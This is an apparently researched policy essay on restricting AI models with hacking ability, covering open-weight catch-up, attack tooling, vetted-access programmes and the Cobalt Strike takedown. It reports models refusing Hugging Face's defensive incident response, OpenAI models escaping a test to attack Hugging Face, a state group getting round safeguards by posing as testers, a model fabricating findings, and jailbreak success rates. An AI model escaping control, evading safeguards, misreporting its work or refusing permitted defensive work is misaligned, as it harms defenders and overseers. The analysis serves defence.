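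The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with little security training to problems for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well on them as Opus 4.6, from February. The higher figure comes from the simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives less weight to the networks because it had few of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

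In the newest evaluation, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and released the weights in November, about five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. AISI says the gap has "broadly held".

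The US government treated Mythos 5 as too dangerous for foreigners in June, but by November an open-weight model matched it, at least for attacks on networks. If the government had withdrawn Mythos 5 in December instead, attackers could have downloaded a replacement about as good.

Withdrawing a newer hosted model would be different. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest of AISI's networks. But in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved the network AISI calls its hardest in every run they completed, again with safeguards off. That network has no deliberate route through it, so the models had to find their own. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to solve it every time.

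This is also why measuring the lag in months can mislead. A five-month lag matters much more just after hosted models make a big jump than when they are improving slowly. In July the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind and had not yet matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By December they had matched it, but hosted models had made another jump.

The Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, which gave defenders about seven months before anyone could download a similar AI model. At the simple model's repair rate of 0.5 a month, they would have fixed all but 3% of the flaws found on the first day in that time. Open-source maintainers patched the flaws that Anthropic reported far more slowly, so defenders probably lost much of the benefit of this head start.

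### Whether the lag will last

Moonshot says it doesn't want its open-weight models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, so it removed security-related material from K3.1 Pro's training. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering. K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor, and the version that matched Mythos 5 was the filtered one. Much of a model's hacking ability seems to come from its general programming skill, which Moonshot tried to preserve.

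In October China also proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find flaws. If Chinese developers responded by holding back their strongest weights, the lag would grow, and withdrawing a US model would slow attackers for longer, though they would still have every model that anyone had already downloaded.

Z.ai also offers a substitute, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Z.ai describes it as a programming model with "emergent cyber capabilities", and KrASIA reports that it came second only to Fable 5 in one test of difficult software engineering. Neither AISI nor CAISI seems to have published an evaluation of its hacking ability, so it's uncertain how it compares with the other models.

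The open-weight models are also cheap. At list prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost AISI's testers about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek is weaker, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds by luck, rather than getting stuck in the same place every time.

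Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people would have to rent machines or buy access from a hosting company. Hosting companies can refuse customers, which gives governments some way to restrict use of the model even after its weights are public. But there are many such companies in many countries, and a government that wants to use the model for attacks can afford its own machines.

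### The software around the model

To attack something with a model, somebody has to write software that gives it code or tools, decides what it looks at next, and checks its answers. Mozilla built similar software for defence with its bug-hunting pipeline. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that offensive ability comes from the model and this software together, so restricting the model is necessary but not enough.

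Researchers tested a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary consumer hardware, on a program with nine planted flaws. The full pipeline found all nine. It combined the model with rules that search for suspicious patterns in code, a hand-made collection of exploits, and a standard tool that detects memory errors while a program runs. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, the same model found none of the flaws by making the program crash, but it pointed to the right line of code for two.

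The experiment is good evidence that people can credit a model with what the software around it does. I am more cautious about treating it as evidence that tiny models are dangerous. If the model contributed at most two of the nine flaws, the hand-made parts produced most of the result, and people could search code for suspicious patterns long before language models existed. It is also probably easier to write rules for flaws planted in a single test program than for unknown flaws in a browser.

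Riegler and colleagues describe a more worrying result from another group, whose system, AgentFlow, automatically rewrites the software around a model and keeps the changes that help. Using a mid-sized open-weight model, AgentFlow found ten previously unknown flaws in a real web browser, all of which the browser's maker confirmed. Two were critical and let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. On a separate set of 89 computer tasks, the same model passed between 20% and 80%, depending on which publicly ranked software surrounded it. GPT-5.5 scores about 70% as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. These tests are too different to compare directly, but better software can plausibly make up for using a somewhat weaker model.

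An attacker keeps this software after a model is withdrawn and can connect it to the next one. One objection is that few attackers can build it. AgentFlow used 192 graphics processors for a week, or about 32,000 processor-hours, and its builders were skilled researchers. A typical criminal group doesn't have that hardware or expertise.

Attackers may not need to build their own software, because other people give it away. In November 2026, Britain's NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using software meant for authorised security testing against real targets. The most common package at the time, Artex, was reportedly involved in a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using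 it.

The objection still holds for finding new flaws. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and the AI's tools gave it nothing a typical attacker lacked. The software made attackers faster and more thorough at finding things like forgotten passwords and unprotected services. It also made a lot of noise, which defenders can detect. So an ordinary criminal can download enough software to attack a neglected network, but a system like AgentFlow, which finds new flaws in a browser, still seems to require a well-funded team.

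### Which models attackers actually use

Some attackers use hosted models even though the developer can watch them, which suggests that open-weight models are not a perfect substitute. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, disclosed that November, and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

In Woodward and Rogoyski's account, the group built software around Anthropic's coding agent and presented the work to the model as defensive security testing. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work against about thirty companies and government bodies, including breaking in, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data. The operators stepped in at a few decision points. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the operators had to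 check its work.

This campaign is the strongest evidence that withdrawing a hosted model can hurt capable attackers. A Chinese state group chose an American model even though Chinese ones were available. But open-weight models were six to ten months behind at the time, and the group's other tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones. The group gained speed and volume from the model, and it could probably get much of that from K3.1 Pro today without Anthropic monitoring its use.

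Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes another case, in which the research firm OALABS obtained the working folder of a single hacker who had used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The files are useful evidence because they don't depend on an AI developer reporting misuse of its own product. They also show that some attackers have little need for the newest model. GLM-5.2 has matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated networks since June, so a similar hacker could now work without a hosted model, though perhaps less conveniently.

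The public evidence probably exaggerates how much attackers rely on hosted models. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because it ran on Anthropic's servers. When somebody runs an open-weight model privately, investigators may never find out which model was involved. The NCSC's November warning is useful because it draws on incidents seen from the victims' side. The agency attributes the low cost of these attacks to the testing software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission. The NCSC gives no figures for how many attackers use each.

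A total recall would also cut off the resellers' customers, because their requests still go to the developer's servers. A ban on users of some nationalities might not, since a reseller can sign up with an American identity. In both cases, the customers can buy access to a different hosted model, if they can get it to produce what they need.

That condition matters because some hosted models are much easier to misuse than others. In another experiment, Riegler and colleagues used a team of small models to make 225 attempts to get harmful help from each of two older hosted models. One of the researchers then read the answers that an automated judge had counted as successes, and found that GPT-4o gave usable harmful content in 45.8% of the attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 gave none, although the judge had counted 40% of the attempts on it as successes. Developers have since replaced both models, so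 the results are weak evidence about current ones. Still, an attacker who loses a permissive model and finds only strict ones loses more than the ability scores suggest.

### States, criminal groups and novices

A well-resourced state probably loses the least when a model is withdrawn. The NCSC expected in a 2025 assessment, described in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, that only highly capable states would be able to build their own offensive models by 2027 and that everyone else would use off-the-shelf ones. Such a state also has people skilled enough to finish a half-built exploit, and it can afford to run the largest open-weight models or build something like AgentFlow. It may still want the best hosted model to attack more targets at once, as the espionage group did. Losing that model would reduce the number of attacks more than it would reduce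 what the state can do to any one target.

How much a criminal group loses from a withdrawal depends mostly on whom it attacks. The intrusions the NCSC described relied on familiar weaknesses, and a group that breaks into badly maintained networks can use a cheap open-weight model and free software. Withdrawing the newest hosted model hardly affects it. A group that wants to break into a well-defended company may need new flaws and reliable exploits, which is where the leading hosted models were furthest ahead. After a withdrawal, that group could have to wait several months for an open-weight model to catch up, or pay somebody else for an exploit.

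Novices probably lose the largest share of whatever ability AI gave them, because they can open an account with a hosted model in minutes but would have a much harder time setting up a trillion-parameter model with the right software around it. But safeguards were already blocking many of them from the most dangerous uses of public models, and after a withdrawal they can move to an older hosted model if the developer leaves it running. According to Lawfare, open-weight models speed up experts, but attackers can't simply ask one to run a whole campaign. K3 completed one run in ten, which suggests that this may not hold for much longer, at least for unmonitored networks.

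These differences affect who gains from a withdrawal. A bank that patches quickly and monitors its network is threatened mainly by attackers who need the newest model. It may be safer for a few months if those attackers lose access, provided its suppliers can still find and fix flaws. The trailing-edge organisations discussed earlier would get almost none of this protection.

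## Defenders refused help during an attack, and the vetted-access programmes

In the June shutdown, defenders lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 completely. A month later, the security team at Hugging Face had access to leading hosted models, including Fable 5, but the models refused much of the work the team needed while it was responding to a break-in.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruders were OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability, as described above. They attacked from Thursday 9 July to Monday 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset used two weaknesses in the software that automatically processes datasets to run code on one of the company's servers. The intruders then collected passwords and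 keys and spread to several groups of internal servers over the weekend.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, eventually flagged the break-in. But the system had ranked the alerts too low for anyone to connect them during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report. The refusals came afterwards, so they can't explain why the attack lasted four days.

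The team now had a log of more than 17,000 actions. It needed to work out what the intruder had done and in what order, which credentials the intruder had touched, and which traces were decoys. Nobody could do this quickly by hand, so the team turned to hosted AI models. It had to send them real attack commands, exploit code and the files the intruder had used to control hijacked machines, but the models' safeguards blocked these requests.

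Hugging Face didn't name the models at first. Its later report, as Forlini describes it, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". According to noze, the safeguards didn't distinguish between analysing an exploit and launching one. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass blocked security requests to an Opus model, which helps little if Opus also refuses them.

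The team switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model discussed above, and ran a compressed version on its own servers. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. It also meant that the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

Hugging Face hasn't said how much time it lost to the refusals, but it was at most about three or four days and probably much less. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and by then it had already reconstructed the attack with GLM-5.2. Since the attack had ended by the 13th, the refusals mostly delayed the investigation.

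A slow investigation can still do harm, because stolen keys work until somebody cancels them. Hugging Face seems to have avoided this. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI called on 20 July to ask for help cancelling some stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident and described it for SANS, a security training organisation. Lee attributes the rebuild to scattered test code that looked just like real malware, not to the refusals.

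Another victim might have fared much worse. Hugging Face hosts AI models, so it had suitable hardware and staff who knew how to run GLM-5.2. A hospital with neither might have spent days going through the logs by hand.

The intrusion is very well documented, because the attacker's owner and the victim both published accounts. The evidence for the refusals comes mainly from Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Hugging Face was already using open-source models for its investigation when the two teams first spoke, but doesn't discuss why. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models. However, its team reviewed the post-mortem that Lee co-wrote, and it said explicitly that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

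Before it knew who the attacker was, Hugging Face complained that its own work was blocked while the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". The attack turned out to come from models whose safeguards OpenAI had reduced for a test, which no criminal could have arranged. So the incident doesn't show that criminals can easily get round the safeguards on hosted models. But the complaint is still reasonable, because a criminal could have downloaded GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did.

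### The OpenCode breach

OpenCode makes a tool that lets programmers use AI models from several developers. On the night of 16 October 2026, somebody broke into an old part of its Console service, which stores the keys teams use to reach those models. OpenCode says the breach affected 1.4% of Console users and was related to a large-scale attempt to train one AI model on another's answers (Poireault, 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*).

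Partway through its response to the breach, OpenCode's team reportedly ran into refusals that stopped once it had vetted access. If that is right, approval can come fast enough to help during a live incident. But there is much less evidence for this than for the Hugging Face case. Poireault covers the breach, the company's statements and the advice to customers without mentioning refusals or vetted access. It is hard to say whether the refusals did any damage without knowing which model refused, what the team had asked for and how long approval took.

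The breach does show a risk in vetted access. Someone who steals an approved team's key may be able to use the less restricted model.

### Why a stricter classifier is a partial withdrawal

When a developer tightens a safety classifier, a team whose work depends on a request that is now blocked has in effect lost the model, even though its account still works and the model still answers most questions. This counts as a withdrawal only if the request used to work. Hugging Face hasn't said whether its models had analysed attack logs before, so it may never have had that access.

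A partial withdrawal is harder to plan for than a total one. A recall makes the news, so everyone affected knows about it within hours, but a team may not discover what a classifier restricts until it sends a request it depends on, possibly in the middle of an attack. When OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that its new monitoring might affect security professionals while it adjusted its classifiers. But a team can't work out from such a general warning which of its tasks will fail.

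Defenders can also fail to notice that a model is withholding help. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a second-hand Ukrainian report on complaints from the industry, describes users who sent the same request on different days and got a full answer, a shortened safe version or a refusal. After a refusal, a team at least knows to look elsewhere, but a shortened answer might leave out the one detail that shows a patch doesn't work.

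Removing the classifier doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it is usually only the outer layer of protection. The developer has also trained the model itself to refuse some things. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that separate the two. OpenAI wrote a set of advanced security requests, such as chaining exploits or getting past a login, and counted how often each version of its models complied:

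| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the outer safeguards removed for vetted users | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained to refuse less | 95.0% |

Removing the outer layer hardly changed anything, so nearly all of these refusals came from the model's training. OpenAI had to train another model to get rid of them.

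OpenAI chose these requests for being risky, so the figures don't show that ordinary users lose 98% of useful defensive work. One example asks for a Mac tool that bypasses the system's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. A thief would want such a tool, but a professional tester might also want it to show a client how exposed its laptops are. OpenAI also measured only whether the models complied, not whether the results were any good.

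A classifier does have advantages over a recall, because it leaves other work alone and slows attackers who use the same public model. A team can also find out in advance what the classifier blocks by running its emergency tasks on old attack data. If the classifier blocks any of those tasks, the team can apply for better access or prepare another model. Lee recommends preparing and testing another model, and does not consider an exception process a fallback.

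### The reasoning behind differential access

A developer can block a risky request for everyone, or try to work out who is asking. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, argued for the second approach in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025). It proposed that developers use "differential access", deliberately giving defenders better access to AI hacking abilities than others get.

The framework has three levels, with stricter limits for more dangerous abilities. At the first, "promote access", the developer makes an ability widely available and encourages defenders to use it. At the second, "manage access", users' access depends on who they are and what they do. At the third, "deny by default", the developer withholds the ability from almost everyone. Even at this level, the institute wants some defenders to have it, because attackers will probably get something similar later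 and defenders need time to prepare.

The simple model gives a rough estimate of how much vetted access could help. Suppose defenders find a given flaw at a rate of 0.04 a month without the less restricted AI model and 0.10 with it, while attackers stay at 0.02. Vetted access then cuts the attackers' chance of finding the flaw first from 33.3% to 16.7%. If an approved account leaks and doubles the attackers' rate to 0.04, their chance rises to 28.6%. The leak removes most of the benefit, although defenders are still slightly better off than if nobody had access.

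So the argument depends heavily on whether the developer can tell defenders from attackers and keep accounts secure. It also depends on whether the approved defenders are the people who must make the repairs. If a large company finds a flaw in a library that one volunteer maintains, the volunteer still has to fix it. Project Glasswing had this weakness too.

### What the programmes offer

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber both follow this logic. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. In November 2026 OpenAI added a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, which has its own approval process. The table summarises the terms on OpenAI's help page and what InternetUA reports about Anthropic's programme.

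| Programme | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What stays barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Security professionals | Fewer automatic refusals | Clearly harmful actions |
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals for sorting flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking patches | Most advanced exploit work; the newest models keep their ordinary safeguards |
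| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Companies | Fewer refusals on the newest models; GPT-5.6-Cyber | Systems the user has no permission to test; use on behalf of customers |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Companies with Red access and a separate approval | OpenAI's most specialised security model | As for Red |

OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Since 1 September, OpenAI has also required individuals in Daybreak to log in with a physical security key. GPT-6 Cyber works only from network addresses that the company has registered, which should make a stolen key much less useful elsewhere.

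The remaining restrictions depend more on permission than on technique. In OpenAI's testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote the Mac tool described above, but even approved users may use such a tool only on systems they own or have permission to test. In an earlier version of the terms, OpenAI said its safeguards would still block credential theft, the spreading of malware and attacks on other people's systems. Software can't easily check whether a client has signed a contract, so OpenAI relies partly on identity checks, monitoring and the user's legal promises.

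These descriptions of the two companies' programmes don't give approval times. OpenAI says only that it reviews each request and that approval isn't automatic. It announced on 21 July that it had added Hugging Face, one day after the two companies discovered that they were investigating the same incident. But OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, so other applicants shouldn't expect to be added as quickly.

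How much a wait for approval matters depends on the work. Suppose the team with twenty-five known but unfixed flaws repairs them at half speed for a month while it waits. In the simple model, attackers would find about 0.2 more of those flaws before the team fixed them, so a month's delay is tolerable for a planned bug hunt. But approval that arrives a month later is useless to a team with an intruder in its network, which needs to have been approved before the attack.

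After approval, an administrator still has to enable the extra permissions for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's Codex app, the user then has to turn on a Daybreak switch, which is off by default. These steps limit accidents and misuse, but an approved engineer can still get refusals in an emergency because nobody finished the setup.

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and older general models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest. Teams that have only Blue must choose between a better model that refuses more and an older one that refuses less, unless they get Red. OpenAI has also tightened the rules for individuals. In August, it said both levels were open to approved individuals, but its help page now says individuals can't apply for Red, although some have it as an exception.

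Lacking access to the specialised model may matter less than expected. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, but worse at finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. On ExploitBench, the general model did best within the standard limit on the number of steps. A team that mainly finds and fixes bugs could do well with the general model, but it probably wouldn't suit a team that has to prove a complicated attack works, because it would refuse most of that team's requests.

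OpenAI's better evidence for the specialised models comes from work on real software. Its researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's engine that together let an attacker corrupt memory and break out of one of its protective layers. Google fixed the problem. They also found over 400 flaws in a widely used operating system kernel that could give an attacker more control over the machine than they should have. The security firm SpecterOps, a customer, said that in under a day the model finished work that earlier models hadn't completed after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its announcement, so it is a best case.

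### Limited releases

Vetted access can also be the first stage of an ordinary release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 this way, first to the government-approved partners mentioned above. It announced the restriction on 26 June, and GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public by late July, so the restricted stage lasted about a month at most.

Unlike the Fable 5 order, this restriction couldn't interrupt anyone's repairs. If the government's concerns about Fable 5 had come up during a limited release like GPT-5.6's, it could have kept the model from the public without taking it away from anybody. A limited release still has a drawback, because only the approved partners can use the model to find flaws in the meantime, and in GPT-5.6's case the government had a say in who they were.

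OpenAI has since held back other models on its own initiative. In early August it delayed Astra after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, but Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because in the wrong hands it might make attacks much more powerful. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to stay within the limits that researchers set, an obvious concern after July.

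OpenAI is also retiring a vetted model gradually. GPT-5.5-Cyber is closed to new customers, but existing customers can use it through OpenAI's API until 1 February 2027, and OpenAI tells them to move to another model before then. This is a routine product change, not a response to a security emergency, but it gives defenders time to finish or move their work, which they didn't get in June.

### Complaints from defenders

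The developers acknowledge that their safeguards block legitimate work, as OpenAI did in its August announcement. Axios reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. People disagree about whether vetted access fixes the problem.

One complaint is that approved users still get refusals. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, said it is nearly impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, according to InternetUA. A suspected flaw may be impossible to reach in practice, or may depend on an unusual configuration. Anley's point is strongest for outside consultants, who have to convince a client that a repair is urgent. Mozilla, which controls its own code, usually doesn't need an exploit.

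OpenAI mainly points to the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% between its two specialised models, which it says addressed researchers' complaints about the earlier one. That helps companies with Red access. OpenAI advises everyone else to check that they are using the approved account and settings, and to contact support if it has blocked a clearly defensive request. It also has a separate troubleshooting page for unexpected safety messages. These steps are reasonable for routine work, but few defenders would want to open a support ticket during a break-in.

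Some complaints come from people whose work helps explain why developers are cautious. Paolo Stagno is technical director of Crowdfense, which buys and sells exploits for undisclosed flaws. He said that the company uses leading hosted models mostly to take programs apart, and that it searches for flaws and writes exploits on local models to keep the material in house. Crowdfense's work may be legal, but a flaw that it keeps secret stays unfixed, so a programme meant to speed up repairs has good reason to treat the company differently from Mozilla.

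Small open-source projects have a stronger complaint. O'Shei (2026), a software developer, argues in the blog post *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford it, while the independent maintainers whose code those companies use don't have corporate security budgets. O'Shei says teams at Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are using GPT-6 Cyber. Cisco and Palo Alto Networks had already had early access to Mythos Preview.

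A maintainer can still get some help. Anyone can use OpenAI's ordinary models to review code and write patches, and an individual can apply for Daybreak Blue to get help with checking reports. For overstretched maintainers, that may be more useful than a model that finds more flaws. But a single volunteer can't apply for Red or GPT-6 Cyber, even if millions of people depend on their code. OpenAI says it is working with open-source developers to report and fix what its models find. That gets the findings to the right people, but OpenAI and its approved customers still decide which projects to examine.

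Companies without a security team face a similar barrier, because Daybreak users can't offer their access to customers. OpenAI partly solves this with a separate partner programme that lets approved security firms build the models into their products and services. A small company could then benefit without applying for access, if it can pay one of those firms.

Foreign teams have had less certain access, mostly because of decisions by the US government. When Mythos 5 came back on 26 June, it went first to American organisations, and the first users of GPT-5.6 needed the government's approval. OpenAI's help page lists no nationality requirement for Daybreak, and governments can apply, but a team abroad can't be sure that the US government won't restrict the next model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in OpenAI's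 announcement of the July incident.

Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thinks the current policy pushes law-abiding professionals towards Chinese open-weight models such as GLM, which they can run without anyone's approval. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, and this worked because the model was good enough to read an attacker's logs. A team that needed to find a new flaw in a browser would have lost much more by switching, since the best hosted models were then well ahead at that.

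## Cobalt Strike: cutting off attackers while defenders kept the tool

The restrictions described so far also hindered defenders, who lost a model, ran into refusals or had to wait for approval. The campaign against criminals' copies of Cobalt Strike, a tool for simulating break-ins, is the best evidence that a restriction can avoid this. It began in 2023 and targeted only unlicensed copies, so security teams that had bought the tool could keep using it.

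### What the tool does and how criminals got it

Security testers use Cobalt Strike to imitate what an attacker does after a break-in. A tester installs a small program called Beacon on one computer in a client's network. Beacon contacts a command-and-control server, which the tester controls, and carries out the instructions it receives. The tester can then try to reach other machines and see whether the client's security team notices. The tool dates from 2012, according to The Record's *Cobalt Strike*. Fortra, the software company that now owns it, vets its customers and limits how they can use the tool.

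Criminals want to do the same things, and Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) says they have been getting pirated copies from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s. It says the free guides and training videos made the tool easy to use, even for people with little skill. The criminals typically email someone a link or attachment that installs Beacon, then use it to steal data and install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

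Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, altered to run without a licence, to the attack on Ireland's health service. It also links the ransomware families that criminals spread with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Hackers acting in the interests of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran used cracked copies too.

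### The court order and the police operation

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York granted an order to Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares information about threats to healthcare. Their case included copyright claims, because criminals had altered and abused Fortra's and Microsoft's code.

The order couldn't remove cracked copies from criminals' computers, so the campaign targeted their servers. Beacon is useless to an attacker if it can't reach the attacker's server. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC told Pallardy (*Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals*) that the order would let Microsoft take over the servers' internet addresses, which would free the infected computers from the criminals' control. The three organisations could also notify internet providers and national response teams, who would help take the servers offline.

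They didn't expect this to stop the criminals, though Weiss thought it would strain their resources. In TechTarget's *Microsoft Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike* (2023), Microsoft's Hogan-Burney predicted that the criminals would look for new hosts, and said the company would therefore seek a permanent injunction.

The police operation, called Morpheus, ran from 24 to 28 June 2024. The NCA led it and Europol coordinated it. The police and their private partners flagged 690 internet addresses at 129 providers in 27 countries, and 593 of the addresses were offline by the end of the week. The investigation had begun in 2021 and collected almost 1.2 million technical clues, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024).

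The 593 are addresses, not criminals or prevented attacks. One group can run many servers, and it can rent another when it loses one.

### Fortra's 80%

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (March 2025) reported that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between detecting a copy and taking it down had dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

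Fortra gives no starting number and doesn't explain how it counted. It also sells the product, so it has an interest in showing that the abuse is under control. ITPro describes the figure as the number of copies seen "on a daily basis". A daily count of servers depends on how many new ones appear and how long each one lasts. If criminals set up as many servers as before, but each stayed online for one week instead of five, the daily count would fall by 80%.

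Fortra hasn't published the earlier survival time, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from faster takedowns, though they were part of the plan. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) credits much of the speed to automated checks and notices to hosting companies.

### What Spamhaus counted

Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malware, counts the command-and-control servers it identifies in each half-year. The table combines figures from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024) and later editions. Sliver and Havoc are free, open-source tools that do much the same job as Cobalt Strike.

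| Period | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 140 | 6,568 |
| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 163 | 4,176 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 | 4,424 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 | 5,742 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 | 5,870 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 | 4,475 |

Between late 2023 and late 2024, Spamhaus's count of Cobalt Strike servers fell by about 34%, much less than Fortra's 80%. Both figures could be right, because Spamhaus counts every server it finds in six months, however briefly the server was online. If a third fewer servers appeared and each lasted 70% less time, the number online on an average day would fall by 80%. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, so this is only a rough check.

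The police operation is hard to see in these numbers. The 41% drop in early 2024 came almost entirely before the operation, which ended two days before the half-year did. The count then rose by 12% in the following six months, according to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025). It might have risen further without the operation, but criminals were evidently able to replace what they lost. Recorded Future, a security company that also tracks such servers, found in its *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) that law enforcement actions often had only a temporary impact.

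The largest fall came in early 2026. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) reports a 68% drop in Cobalt Strike command-and-control servers, and leaves open whether the cause was takedowns, a change in attackers' tactics, or both. Part of the drop was a general decline, because the number of other command-and-control servers Spamhaus counted also fell, by 23%.

Changes in Chinese hosting may explain some of the rest. Bridewell, a security firm that focuses on British infrastructure, found in its *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* that China hosted 42% of the Cobalt Strike servers it tracked in 2025, mostly on the clouds of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. In early 2026, Spamhaus' count of criminal servers of all kinds in China fell from 3,371 to 1,409. If Chinese cloud companies had become stricter, Cobalt Strike would have lost more servers than most tools. Any such change may have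 been a response to Fortra's notices, but neither Spamhaus nor Fortra has shown that.

### Did attackers move to other tools?

Some attackers probably switched to other tools. From late 2023 to early 2026, Spamhaus' count of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 4,518, while its counts for Sliver and Havoc rose by a combined 2,425. Even if every added server belonged to a former Cobalt Strike user, those two tools would have replaced only about half of the servers that disappeared. Other attackers may have moved to tools outside the table or hidden their servers better.

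The timing doesn't suggest a simple switch from Cobalt Strike to Sliver, though. When Cobalt Strike fell sharply in early 2024, Sliver fell too. The first time in the table that Sliver rose while Cobalt Strike fell was the second half of 2025, based on figures from Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2026). That was more than two years after the court order. Attackers who lost a server seem to have first set up Cobalt Strike somewhere else, as Hogan-Burney predicted. Some may have left Cobalt Strike later because security teams watch for it more closely than for newer tools.

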